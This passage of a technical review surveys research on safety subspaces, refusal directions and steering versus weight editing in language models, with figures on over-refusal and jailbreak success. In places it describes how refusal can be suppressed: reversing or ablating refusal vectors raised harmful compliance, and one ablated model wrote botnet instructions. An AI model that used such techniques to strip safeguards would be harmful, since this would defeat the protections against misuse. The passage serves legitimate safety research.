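$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert Q_V^\top Q_W \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V,\ k_W)}$$

Here $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ hold the main directions of the two changes, and $k_V$ and $k_W$ are the numbers of those directions. The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix product. The score is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for subspaces at right angles. In a 100-dimensional space, two planes that share one direction and are otherwise at right angles score 0.5, while two random planes score 0.02 on average.

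Alignment makes a model safer, and harmful training makes it less safe. If both acted on a dedicated safety subspace, their weight changes should overlap more with each other than with the change from mathematics training. No layer of the aligned models showed this pattern, and the mathematical and harmful changes generally overlapped most. Those two training runs started from the same weights, which could make their changes similar regardless of content. But that wouldn't explain the results in the models that Ponkshe and colleagues had tuned for safety themselves. There, the mathematical change overlapped most with the safety change, and the harmful change overlapped with the safety change much less.

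The fourth experiment applied the score to activations. The researchers ran 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets through the models and recorded the residual stream at the last generated token. The datasets were competition mathematics, BeaverTails, and ToxiGen, a collection of statements that includes hate speech. Activations from mathematical and harmful prompts overlapped more than chance would predict, and in some models they overlapped more than those from the two harmful datasets did with each other. Replacing the mathematics with harmless prompts from a dataset about refusal gave similar results in Qwen-2.5 1.5B.

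### Same main directions, different averages

These findings need not contradict the steering results, in which Arditi and colleagues turned refusal on and off with a single direction in each of 13 models, because the overlap score compares the directions along which activations are largest, while the refusal direction is the difference between two average activations.

Suppose harmful requests produce the activations (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and harmless ones produce (10, −1) and (−10, −1). The first entry accounts for 99% of the squared length in both sets, so both have the main direction (1, 0) and their overlap is 1. The harmful activations average (0, 1) and the harmless ones average (0, −1). The difference between these averages, (0, 2), is at right angles to the shared main direction, and a later layer could separate the two kinds of request perfectly using only the second entry.

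A researcher who wants a subspace to include the difference between harmful and benign activations may have to add it deliberately. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), a paper on guard models (which classify content as harmful or benign), builds a safety subspace from both kinds of activation. It multiplies the difference between their averages by five so that this difference dominates the subspace's top directions.

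Ponkshe and colleagues accept that their claims are compatible with steering. They argue that steering shows certain directions control refusal in one version of a model, at certain layers and for certain prompts, but not that those directions concern only safety or survive further training. This distinction is fair, but it also limits what their fourth experiment can show. Overlap between the main directions doesn't rule out a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, and the steering experiments show that such a direction often exists.

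LSSF is harder to reconcile with their view, because Zhou and colleagues describe its low-rank safety subspace as isolated from general ability. But the two papers tested different things. Zhou and colleagues took the subspace from activations during refusals, not from a weight change, and showed only that it works well as a filter. The choice of directions seems to have mattered, because deleting random entries with DARE left the reasoning score as low as with no filter. So LSSF can pick out a selective edit, but this doesn't show that mathematics training leaves those directions unchanged. Projecting the weight update from mathematics training onto the subspace, with random directions as a control, would test that.

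How concentrated safety appears also depends on the coordinates used for the weights. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) cite the finding that safety is entangled with general learning, but argue that changing coordinates can reduce this entanglement. They replace each weight matrix $W$ with $WU$, where the columns of $U$ are the main directions of the layer's inputs on harmful prompts paired with refusals. Each column of $WU$ gives the layer's response to one of those directions, rather than to one entry of the input. They then freeze the 10% of entries that most affect the model's refusals and fine-tune the rest.

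After this training, attacks on Llama-2-7B succeeded 14.67% of the time on average. The rate was 53.84% with no weights frozen, 33.95% with 10% of the original weights frozen, and 18.43% with half frozen. Freezing a few entries in the new coordinates preserved safety better than freezing five times as many of the original weights. This suggests that safety is concentrated in those entries, but it doesn't show that safety is isolated there, because the entries could also serve other purposes.

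Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found a partial separation within steering vectors. Vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness made three models more vulnerable to jailbreaks. For each vector $v$, the researchers trained a direction $\hat{r}$ of length 1 and removed it:

$$v^* = v - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top v$$

The training rewarded refusals of harmful requests, subject to limits on how far the vector's intended effect could change and on refusals of harmless requests. Average attack success rates were as follows:

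| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Trained direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the standard refusal direction helped much less, so most of the damage came from elsewhere in the vector. In both Qwen models, the corrected vector brought the rate below that of the unsteered model, so it also added some resistance to attacks. These results show that a developer can separate jailbreak resistance from three particular traits, but they don't show that safety can be separated from everything else a model does.

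### When task vectors add cleanly

Ilharco and colleagues suspected that task vectors combine well because they are nearly at right angles. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, proposed a more exact condition, weight disentanglement. For two tasks with separate sets of inputs, $D_1$ and $D_2$, it requires

$$f(x;\ \theta_0 + \alpha_1\tau_1 + \alpha_2\tau_2) = \begin{cases} f(x;\ \theta_0 + \alpha_1\tau_1) & \text{if } x \in D_1 \\ f(x;\ \theta_0 + \alpha_2\tau_2) & \text{if } x \in D_2 \\ f(x;\ \theta_0) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

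where $f$ is the model's output and $\theta_0$ its starting weights. Each task vector may change the output only on its own task's inputs. That is a stricter demand than adding, but it doesn't require scaling, because the output on each task can still depend on $\alpha$ in a nonlinear way.

The researchers measured interference between tasks by counting how often adding a second task vector changed a classification on the first task's inputs. In CLIP, a model that links images and text, such errors were rare at low strengths and became more common when both vectors' strengths exceeded 1. This separation between tasks seems to come from pretraining. Small CLIP networks trained separately on eight tasks from random starting weights averaged 48.5% accuracy, but adding the eight task vectors together gave only 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network.

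The nonlinear part of the model contributed to its accuracy on the eight combined tasks, so it isn't enough to say that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the model behaves linearly. When the researchers put ordinary task vectors into a linear approximation of the model, the same kind that EnchTable uses in training, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 57.1%.

But training the vectors in the straight-line version from the start, a method known as tangent-space fine-tuning, brought the combined model's accuracy to 76.5%. Subtracting one of these vectors reduced accuracy on the unwanted task from 48.4% to 10.9%, while subtracting an ordinary vector reduced it to 24.0%. Accuracy on a control task was almost the same with both methods. In the largest model, the advantage in combining tasks was smaller, at 88.5% against 85.1% for ordinary vectors.

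Later work explains why disentanglement is hard to achieve. In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) prove that it holds in the straight-line approximation if the tasks use entirely different internal features, but they add that this rarely happens in practice. When tasks share features, adding the vector for one changes the output on the other by roughly the product of that vector and the output's slope with respect to the weights.

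Task vectors can interfere with each other even when they are at right angles. Suppose the safety vector is (1, 0) and the mathematics vector is (0, 2). If the slope of the refusal score on a harmful request is (1, 0), adding the mathematics vector doesn't affect the score. But if the slope is (1, −0.5), adding the mathematics vector lowers the score by 1, which cancels the increase from the safety vector.

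Safety also fits the definition badly, because it has no separate set of inputs. Pictures of cars and handwritten digits don't overlap, but harmful requests occur in every field. A request for help with poisoning someone is both a medical question and a safety problem, so a repaired medical model would need both vectors to handle it. The fact that vectors for image tasks add cleanly is therefore weak evidence that a safety vector will combine cleanly with a medical one.

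### A zero point for refusal

Removing a direction from an activation sets the activation's projection onto that direction to zero, which makes sense only if zero means no refusal. In the toy model, the average projection onto the refusal direction was 2 for harmless requests and 7 for harmful ones, so zero did not mark the absence of refusal. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* argues that researchers should measure refusal from a reference point, such as the average harmless activation. The strength of refusal then includes a constant, which makes it affine rather than strictly linear.

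Its method, affine concept editing, removes the projection, restores the harmless average and then adds the chosen amount of refusal:

$$h' = h - \text{proj}_r h + \text{proj}_r\mu^- + \alpha r, \qquad r = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

Here $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the average activations on harmful and harmless requests. With $r$ = (4, 3), the harmless request (2, 1) from the earlier example moves to (1.84, 0.88) at $\alpha = 0$, where its projection onto $r$ is 2, and to (5.84, 3.88) at $\alpha = 1$, where its projection is 7. Every other request would have the same projections at these values of $\alpha$.

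In tests on ten models, the affine version of steering generally controlled refusal more consistently than contrastive activation addition. Its clearest success was with RWKV v5, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Removing the refusal direction made this model produce strings of digits and symbols, whereas with the affine version it gave coherent instructions for building a botnet.

Control was still imperfect. In Llama 3 8B, settings of −0.5 and 1.5 worked better than the theoretical values of 0 and 1. Either the steering vector was inaccurate or some information about refusal remained after the edit. A more thorough method of erasing linear information didn't help and often made control worse.

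The reference point matters for weight edits too, because restoring the harmless average requires a bias term. Moving the reference point doesn't give safety its own subspace, because the direction still encodes whatever else it encoded before.

### Small steps with large effects

Scaling is a reasonable approximation for weak edits. Li and Kasneci trained their corrections at strengths of 0.25 or 0.5 because the response is roughly proportional to strength in that range. At higher strengths it is no longer proportional, which is consistent with the growing error in first-order steering described earlier. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), the probabilities of some tokens rose and then fell as strength increased.

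*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports three patterns as steering strength increased. Steering for autonomy or deference became more effective until the output suddenly collapsed. For eagerness to use tools, middle strengths made performance worse, but high strengths produced a stable new behaviour. For persistence and risk calibration, steering suppressed the model's habit of asking the user but produced no new behaviour. The direction may also need to vary, since *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that the local steering direction differs between regions of activation space.

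Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, trace some of these failures to curvature. They define a loss that is low when the model is likely to start its response with a suitable word, such as "I" for a refusal. They compute the loss's second derivatives with respect to the steering vector, which form a matrix called the steering Hessian. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value are the sharp directions. A small step along them can greatly change the output, while a step along flat directions changes it little.

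Suppose a steering vector is (10, 2), with a curvature of 1 along the first entry and 100 along the second. Each entry adds its square times its curvature to the total curvature effect, which gives 100 and 400. The second entry therefore produces 80% of the effect with 4% of the vector's squared length. Setting the second entry to zero leaves (10, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original vector.

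Azizi and colleagues studied 36 combinations of three models, four behaviours and three layers per model. The sharpest direction was 50 to 3,727 times as curved as the flattest. The 15 sharpest directions held only 1–5% of the steering vector's squared length. Steering with that part alone moved the output the wrong way on 53–100% of inputs. Removing that part from the vector improved longer generated text in all 25 tests. The table shows how often two of the models refused harmful requests when the vector was meant to strengthen refusal, with ranges across layers.

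| Model | No steering | Original vector | Sharp part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 36–44% | 88–98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 24–52% | 74–76% |

A further experiment suggests that the sharp directions are not the unsafe ones. Azizi and colleagues reversed the vectors to suppress refusal, and removing the sharp part made this attack stronger. The share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse rose from 68% to 80% in Qwen and from 33% to 40% in Llama. The sharp part rarely produced harmful compliance on its own. When steered with it alone, Qwen fully complied with 2% of requests and gave incoherent partial answers to another 40%. They therefore regard these directions as noise that makes steering less reliable, whether toward refusal or away from it.

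The sharp directions were also nearly unrelated to the directions along which activations vary most. The average cosine between the two subspaces was 0.077, about what two random subspaces would give. How much activations vary along a direction is therefore a poor guide to how strongly that direction affects the output. This is another reason not to infer too much from the overlap between harmful and mathematical prompts.

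Some of the improvement may be due to a poor original vector. Azizi and colleagues computed each steering vector from 20 pairs of examples, and their refusal vector made two models refuse less often. Arditi and colleagues, who used 128 examples of each kind, did not have this problem. The curvature estimates also came from only 12 prompts and the first generated token, so they may be less accurate for the rest of a long answer.

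## Comparisons at equal levels of refusal

Weight edits and steering vectors both have an adjustable strength. Raising it usually makes a model refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones, so a single pair of refusal rates describes only one setting of a method. To compare two methods fairly, researchers have to adjust them so that the model refuses the same share of harmful requests under each and then compare the side effects, or match the side effects and compare how often the model refuses harmful requests.

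The choice of setting can determine which method performs better. Kasliwal and colleagues trained a weight edit across every layer of Gemma-3-4B to make the model refuse sexual content, and tested the edit at several strengths.

| Strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.8% | 0.8% |
| 1.0 | 83.0% | 3.6% |
| 1.5 | 99.0% | 32.2% |
| 2.0 | 100.0% | 82.0% |

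The paper's own method, C-ΔΘ, refused 74.2% of the same harmful prompts and 3.2% of the harmless ones. The paper's head-to-head table uses the whole-model edit at a strength of 1.5, where it refused ten times as many harmless prompts as C-ΔΘ. At a strength of 1.0, the whole-model edit refused 8.8 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than C-ΔΘ and only 0.4 points more of the harmless ones, so most developers would prefer it to C-ΔΘ.

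### How C-ΔΘ works

C-ΔΘ is a weight edit restricted to the components that seem to matter most for refusing one category of request. It needs pairs of similar prompts that should get different treatment. One pair for the crime category is "Write three adjectives that describe a day" and "Write three words for plotting a heist". The prompts come from the public dataset that accompanied CAST, with 700 training examples per category. The method has five steps:

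1. Build two reference distributions for the model's next token, $p_{\text{refuse}}$ from typical refusals and $p_{\text{comply}}$ from typical compliant answers.
2. Score every output channel of every MLP (except in the first layer) by how much it affects whether the model's own prediction is closer to the first reference or the second. A channel is one entry of the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream.
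3. Keep the 15% or 20% of channels with the highest scores and freeze all other weights.
4. Fine-tune two copies of the model on harmful prompts. One copy, $\theta^+$, learns to begin with a refusal, and the other, $\theta^-$, learns to begin with a phrase such as "Sure! Allow me to".
5. Subtract the second copy from the first and add a multiple of the difference to the original model: $\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha(\theta^+ - \theta^-)$.

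The quantity behind the scores in step 2 is

$$J = \text{KL}(p_{\text{refuse}} \,\|\, p) - \text{KL}(p_{\text{comply}} \,\|\, p)$$

where $p$ is the model's prediction for the first token of its answer, and KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. $J$ falls as the model gets closer to refusing. To score a channel, the method estimates how much $J$ would change if the channel's value moved from what it is on the harmless prompt to what it is on the harmful one. It ignores the sign of the change and averages over many pairs.

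The slope of $J$ at a single point can give a bad estimate of a channel's effect. Suppose a channel moves from 0 to 2 and adds the square of its value to the score. The slope at 0 is 0, so the channel appears to have no effect. The slopes at 1/3, 1 and 5/3 are 2/3, 2 and 10/3, which average 2. Multiplying this average by the movement of 2 gives 4, the true effect. This method is called integrated gradients, and Kasliwal and colleagues use it with three steps.

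Subtracting one copy's weights from the other's removes whatever both copies learned. Suppose two weights start at (1.0, 1.0), and end at (1.3, 1.2) in the refusing copy and (0.9, 1.2) in the complying copy. Training raised the second weight in both copies, perhaps because both learned to begin with a short stock phrase. The difference is (0.4, 0), so the final edit changes only the first weight.

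Kasliwal and colleagues describe C-ΔΘ as editing less than 5% of the model's parameters, although step 3 keeps 15% or 20% of the eligible channels. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 20% setting selects 25,395 of the 126,976 eligible channels. Each channel has 14,336 weights, so the selection contains about 364 million weights, or 4.5% of the model's eight billion.

### Six models and five categories

The main experiment covered six Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and five categories of prompt: crime, hate speech, health, legal questions and sexual content. Each of the 30 combinations of model and category used 500 new prompts from the category and 500 harmless ones. The table gives the crime results for two of the models. The weight edit without selection changes the same family of MLP weights as C-ΔΘ but skips the step that locates the important channels. Kasliwal and colleagues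 chose the strength of this edit so that it would refuse harmful prompts at a rate close to that of C-ΔΘ.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful refused | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless refused | Gemma-3-4B, harmful refused | Gemma-3-4B, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 42.2% | 1.2% | 34.8% | 0.4% |
| Plain steering | 84.6% | 25.0% | 90.2% | 68.0% |
| CAST | 81.8% | 1.8% | 78.4% | 19.4% |
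| Weight edit without selection | 86.0% | 15.4% | 83.0% | 3.0% |
| C-ΔΘ | 83.6% | 2.6% | 90.8% | 2.8% |

Llama refused a similar share of the harmful prompts under all four methods, so the methods can be compared at nearly equal levels of refusal. It refused 125 of the 500 harmless prompts with plain steering, 77 with the weight edit without selection, 13 with C-ΔΘ and 9 with CAST. CAST and C-ΔΘ are too close to rank, especially since each result comes from a single training run.

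In Gemma, C-ΔΘ was clearly better than CAST on both measures. The weight edit without selection also refused few harmless prompts, so selection made much less difference to over-refusal there.

CAST failed when its check triggered too often or too rarely. On crime prompts with Llama-3.2-1B, CAST refused 48.6% of harmless prompts, the same share as plain steering, so the check was probably triggering on everything. With Llama-3.2-3B, the check rarely triggered, and CAST refused 28.8% of health prompts and 13.6% of legal ones, compared with 80.2% and 70.0% for plain steering.

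C-ΔΘ didn't always beat CAST, although Kasliwal and colleagues conclude that it is better than all three alternatives at matched levels of refusal of harmful prompts. On legal prompts with Gemma-3-12B, CAST refused 47.4% of the target prompts and 2.2% of the harmless ones, while C-ΔΘ refused 36.2% and 11.8%. Across the 12 combinations that involve health or legal prompts, CAST refused more than 10% of harmless prompts in five and C-ΔΘ in four. The highest rate for C-ΔΘ was 15.8%, on legal prompts with Gemma-2-9B, although the paper's conclusion reports a maximum of 12.8%.

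C-ΔΘ was generally much weaker on health and legal prompts. It refused 67–91% of crime prompts and 72–93% of hate prompts, but only 14–66% of health prompts and 26–65% of legal ones. Kasliwal and colleagues suggest that models represent the boundaries of these two categories less distinctly. A simpler explanation is that the health and legal prompts aren't harmful in the ordinary sense. One health example is "Write three words on feeling unwell today", and a legal one is "Write three terms defining a court verdict". A model that declined either would normally count as over-refusing. For these categories, the experiment measures how well a developer can make a model avoid a topic. As in the tests of CAST and ROSI, the harmless prompts that the model was meant to answer were also too easy to be a strong test of over-refusal.

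Results on other tests of harmful requests were better. On WildJailbreak, the five edited versions of Llama-3.1-8B refused between 53.4% and 92.4% of prompts, up from 32.0% for the original. But the edits also increased refusals outside the categories they targeted. With the crime edit, Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of a benchmark's prompts about sexual and related sensitive content, up from 67.5%. A developer who wants a model to refuse crime requests and keep its existing policy on everything else would need to check for such changes.

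Merging edits was also less reliable than the crime results suggest. When Kasliwal and colleagues merged the edits for sexual content and health in Llama-3.2-3B, the refusal rate fell from 51.8% to 32.6% for sexual prompts and from 35.8% to 28.6% for health prompts.

The edits mostly did little harm to ordinary abilities. In Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU scores stayed within 1.0 point of the original's 63.1%, and GSM8K scores within 1.2 points of 84.4%. Instruction following declined more, and the edit for sexual content lowered the IFEval score from 73.9% to 65.4%. The MMLU results for Gemma-2-9B are hard to interpret. The unmodified model scored 33.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and every edit raised its score, by as much as 7.6 points. The increases probably reflect a problem with the format of its answers, not new knowledge. Kasliwal and colleagues report these scores only for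 the unmodified models and C-ΔΘ, so they don't show whether CAST or plain steering reduces utility more at the same level of refusal.

### How much the selection contributes

Kasliwal and colleagues attribute the gap between C-ΔΘ and the weight edit without selection to the located channels. But the two edits were also trained differently. The edit without selection used LoRA for 25 passes through the data, while C-ΔΘ updated the chosen weights directly for 8 passes. C-ΔΘ was also not always better. On sexual content with Llama-3.1-8B, both edited models refused about 64% of harmful prompts, but the C-ΔΘ model refused 7.2% of harmless prompts, compared with 3.8% for the model edited without selection.

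In a second, cleaner test, the researchers repeated C-ΔΘ with the lowest-scoring channels instead of the highest, keeping the training, the number of channels and the strength the same. Llama-3.1-8B refused harmful prompts about 20 points more often on average with the highest-scoring channels than with the lowest. In Gemma-3-4B, the average advantage was under 4 points, and on health prompts the model refused more harmful and harmless prompts with the lowest-scoring channels.

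Keeping the strength equal does not keep over-refusal equal, however. On health prompts, the Llama model edited in its highest-scoring channels refused 51.4% of the target prompts and 10.8% of the harmless ones, against 19.0% and 0.8% for the lowest-scoring channels. A stronger edit to the lowest-scoring channels might have closed some of that gap. In three cases, the two versions happened to refuse exactly the same share of harmless prompts:

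| Model and category | Harmless refused by both | Harmful refused, lowest-scoring channels | Harmful refused, highest-scoring channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, hate | 1.0% | 74.6% | 83.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B, crime | 2.8% | 79.8% | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B, sexual | 3.2% | 70.6% | 74.2% |

Selecting channels by importance helped in all three, by 4 to 11 points. But on crime prompts, training the supposedly least important channels also raised Gemma's refusal rate from 34.8% to 79.8%, so most of the improvement there didn't depend on finding the right channels.

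Training two opposed copies may matter at least as much. Kasliwal and colleagues also fine-tuned each model only on harmful prompts with refusals, using LoRA throughout the model. The resulting models refused 93–100% of harmful prompts, but also 18.6–99.2% of harmless ones. This baseline had no adjustable strength, and its training data contained no harmless prompts with helpful answers, so it poorly represents refusal training as developers normally do it.

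### Steer2Edit against more selective steering

Steer2Edit, which turns steering vectors into edits for individual attention heads and neurons, allows a better test of whether weight edits have an advantage over steering. Sun and colleagues compared it with two steering methods that also act only on selected parts of the model. ITI trains a linear classifier on each attention head to tell positive from negative responses, then steers the heads that separate them best. AUSteer finds individual activation units that respond differently to the two kinds of response and scales their values.

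The model was Llama-2-7B-Chat. Safety is the share of harmful requests refused, averaged over two attacks that attach optimised text to the request. Utility is average accuracy on school mathematics, programming and commonsense questions. For each steering method, the table lists a balanced setting and the setting with the highest safety.

| Method | Safety | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 49.9% | 35.5% |
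| ITI, balanced | 70.5% | 27.2% |
| ITI, highest safety | 81.8% | 9.0% |
| AUSteer, balanced | 77.2% | 30.2% |
| AUSteer, highest safety | 87.5% | 16.0% |
| Steer2Edit | 88.2% | 28.0% |

At nearly equal utility, Steer2Edit was almost 18 points safer than ITI. AUSteer has no reported setting at 28% utility, but a straight line between its two settings gives about 79% safety at that level, well below Steer2Edit's. At nearly equal safety, Steer2Edit kept 12 points more utility than AUSteer, but it still reduced the model's original utility by about a fifth.

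Sun and colleagues tuned the methods unequally, searching 16 settings for ITI, 32 for AUSteer, and up to 250 for Steer2Edit in a two-stage search. Each method also selected its own components, so they caution that the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of editing weights instead of activations.

Steer2Edit also made Llama-2-7B-Chat safer than ordinary steering did at a similar rate of over-refusal. The unmodified model already refused 60.1% of a set of harmless prompts that safety-trained models often decline. Ordinary steering at a strength of 0.5 raised this to 65.8%, with 60.5% safety, while Steer2Edit raised it to 66.4%, with 88.1% safety. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that also accepts images, utility was 76.0% with both methods, but safety was 98.2% with Steer2Edit and 85.4% with ordinary steering.

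On Mistral-7B, however, contrastive activation addition at a single layer balanced safety and utility about as well as Steer2Edit, although it did much worse when the goal was truthfulness or shorter reasoning.

Sun and colleagues also included two training-based baselines. Full fine-tuning on refusals made the models refuse more, but it often lowered utility sharply, particularly in Mistral, because the models also refused ordinary questions. Rank-1 LoRA hardly changed anything. Like the fine-tuning baseline for C-ΔΘ, both were trained only on examples of the desired behaviour, so they are weak baselines too.

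### A weight edit and a steering vector together

*Safety Arithmetic* (Hazra, Layek and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method, used both kinds of intervention, so they can be compared within one experiment. It starts from a harm vector, which is a safety vector like RESTA's with the sign reversed. It keeps only the entries with the largest absolute values and subtracts a multiple of these from the model being repaired.

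They then computed a steering vector from about 30 harmful questions, each paired once with a harmful answer and once with a safe one. They took the main direction of the differences between the two sets of activations and added it at every layer and token, rescaling the activation to its original length after each addition.

The table gives attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests, so lower is better.

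| Version | Llama 2, AdvBench | Mistral, AdvBench | Llama 2, HEx-PHI | Mistral, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 19.8% | 61.0% | 42.4% | 54.6% |
| Whole harm vector subtracted | 21.7% | 63.1% | 39.7% | 57.6% |
| Largest entries subtracted | 12.9% | 39.8% | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Steering only | 14.6% | 44.2% | 23.9% | 47.6% |
| Largest entries and steering | 6.2% | 24.2% | 11.8% | 35.2% |

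Subtracting the whole vector made three of the four results slightly worse, while subtracting only its largest entries improved all four. Selecting the largest entries therefore mattered more here than choosing between a filtered weight edit and a steering vector, since those two performed about equally well. The filtered edit had a lower attack success rate than the steering vector in eight of ten combinations of model and test set, mostly by a modest margin.

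The weight edit and steering together did best in all ten. On AdvBench with Mistral, the weight edit alone lowered the attack success rate by 21 points and steering alone by 17. Together they lowered it by 37, nearly the sum. This may mean that they do different things, but two interventions are also stronger than one. Separating these explanations would require comparing the combination with a single, stronger intervention at the same level of over-refusal, and the ablation by Hazra and colleagues reports only attack success rates.

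### Selection or space

The crime results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest that where and when a method intervenes matters more than whether it changes weights or activations. CAST steers activations and C-ΔΘ edits weights, but both are selective, and they performed almost identically. The model refused many harmless prompts under both plain steering and the weight edit without selection.

Steer2Edit has an exact equivalent in activation space, which supports this reading. Making the same changes while the model runs, by rescaling only the part of each component's output that lies along the steering vector, would produce the same 88.2% safety and 28.0% utility. Steer2Edit's lead over ITI and AUSteer must therefore come from which components it changes, how strongly, and on which inputs. Storing the change in the weights makes it easier to deploy but doesn't make it more accurate.

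Sun and colleagues tested whether timing matters by changing which inputs activate their edits. The normal version responds most to inputs that already make a component write along the steering vector. An alternative version responds to inputs that resemble the component's average input, so it acts much more uniformly. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, both versions scored about 88% on safety, but the normal version scored 28.0% on utility and the alternative scored 21.8%. Because both versions are the same kind of weight edit and have nearly equal safety, the difference in utility is good evidence that timing matters.

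The location of a weight edit also matters. An edit that is too broad can do harm, but an edit can also be too narrow to improve safety much. Sun and colleagues adapted AlphaEdit, a method for changing individual facts, to edit refusal in one MLP layer while protecting the model's behaviour on harmless prompts. Safety rose only from 49.9% to 50.3%.

Some results fit this reading less well. In Gemma-3-4B, weight edits without any selection of components did about as well as C-ΔΘ in several categories when used at the right strength. They also beat plain steering, which doesn't select components either. On health prompts, the whole-model edit at a strength of 1.5 refused more target prompts than plain steering (89.0% compared with 84.8%) and fewer harmless ones (40.2% compared with 68.0%).

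That could be a real advantage of weight edits, but the two methods also used different data. Kasliwal and colleagues trained the weight edit on health prompts but built the steering vector from ordinary instructions combined with general refusals. The weight edit's effect could also vary with the input, while plain steering added the same vector every time. Training may therefore produce an edit that acts selectively, even if nobody specifies where it should act.

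A decisive experiment would use the same training data and the same components for weight edits and activation steering, allow both to respond to the input in the same way, and compare them across their full range of strengths. None of these three papers reports such an experiment. The evidence so far suggests that selection matters more than the choice between weights and activations, but it doesn't show that this choice never matters.

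The developers of each new method also ran the comparisons that favour it. This can affect results even when everyone acts in good faith, because people usually know best how to tune their own method. Kasliwal and colleagues adjusted the strength of C-ΔΘ for each category but used a single steering strength for each model, which they chose for most models to give high refusal. CAST refused far fewer harmless prompts in its own developers' tests than in its worst result from the C-ΔΘ experiments, although the models and prompts differed.

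Most of the models were small, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The exception was Llama-2-70B-Chat, on which Steer2Edit had 97.0% safety and 35.7% utility, compared with 79.4% and 37.9% for steering at a strength of 1.5. But steering at 1.0 had almost the same safety, 78.9%, and kept 48.1% utility, close to the original model's 51.8%. Sun and colleagues report no Steer2Edit setting for that model with comparable utility, so their results don't show which method is better when utility can fall by only about four points.

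## Unintended effects on other behaviour

An intervention is specific if it changes only the behaviour it targets. Goyal and Daumé III (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three kinds of specificity:

- **General:** the model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities.
- **Control:** the model keeps behaviour that is closely related to the target. If a developer steers it to stop refusing harmless requests, for example, it should still refuse harmful ones.
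- **Robust:** the related behaviour also survives a change in conditions, such as a jailbreak that disguises the harmful request.

A review of 12 earlier papers on steering found that eight tested general specificity, two at least partly tested control specificity, and none tested robust specificity.

### Less over-refusal, weaker resistance to jailbreaks

Goyal and Daumé III steered four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They compared five ways of finding the steering direction. The training examples also included harmful requests paired with refusals, so that steering would preserve justified refusals. They combined 100 harmful requests with 25 known jailbreaks to make 2,500 disguised requests for testing robustness.

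The table shows results before and after steering with a difference in means. Safety is 1 minus the harm score that a classifier gave the responses.

| Model | Alarming but harmless requests answered | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, disguised harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 92% | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84% → 94% | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
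| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 100% | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 81% | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

The other four methods gave similar results. Only one of the 20 combinations of model and method significantly reduced general ability, and only four significantly reduced safety on plain harmful requests, by at most 0.10. All 20 reduced safety on disguised requests, by as much as 0.30. Safety on disguised requests fell by 0.09 to 0.25 even with the method that makes the steering direction orthogonal to a direction for justified refusal.

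Goyal and Daumé III attribute this to overlapping activations. In Qwen, the activations for disguised harmful requests were close to those for harmless requests, so steering the model towards answering the harmless ones also affected the disguised ones. Suppose a model refuses whenever the projection onto its refusal direction exceeds 4. A plain harmful request has a projection of 7, while the prop-knife question and a disguised harmful request both have 4.5. Steering that subtracts 1 lowers the latter two to 3.5, so the model answers both. It still refuses the plain harmful request, which is now at 6.

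The evidence for this explanation is a plot of the two main directions of variation in one layer of one model. A later layer could still separate the two kinds of request along some other direction, as with the refusal direction discussed earlier under overlap. The loss of robustness is well supported. In a second task, models steered to trust a supplied text over their own memory also became easier to mislead with irrelevant text.

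It is less clear that steering itself caused the increased vulnerability to jailbreaks. Any method that makes a model less inclined to refuse borderline requests might also make it easier to jailbreak. Goyal and Daumé III tested no weight edits, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning to the same level of over-refusal would have caused a smaller increase.

### Vectors for unrelated traits

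Steering a model towards a trait unrelated to refusal can also change how often it complies with harmful requests. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, used contrastive activation addition to steer six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. They then gave the models 100 harmful requests, both on their own and combined with one of two simple jailbreaks. Depending on the trait, the attack success rate rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50.

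Those figures are the extremes. Averaged over traits and strengths, steering changed the success rate on plain requests by only 1.5 to 4.2 points in either direction. With the jailbreaks, the average change was 1.4 to 5.6 points in the smallest Qwen model, Llama and Gemma, and 8.2 to 20.6 points in the three larger Qwen models.

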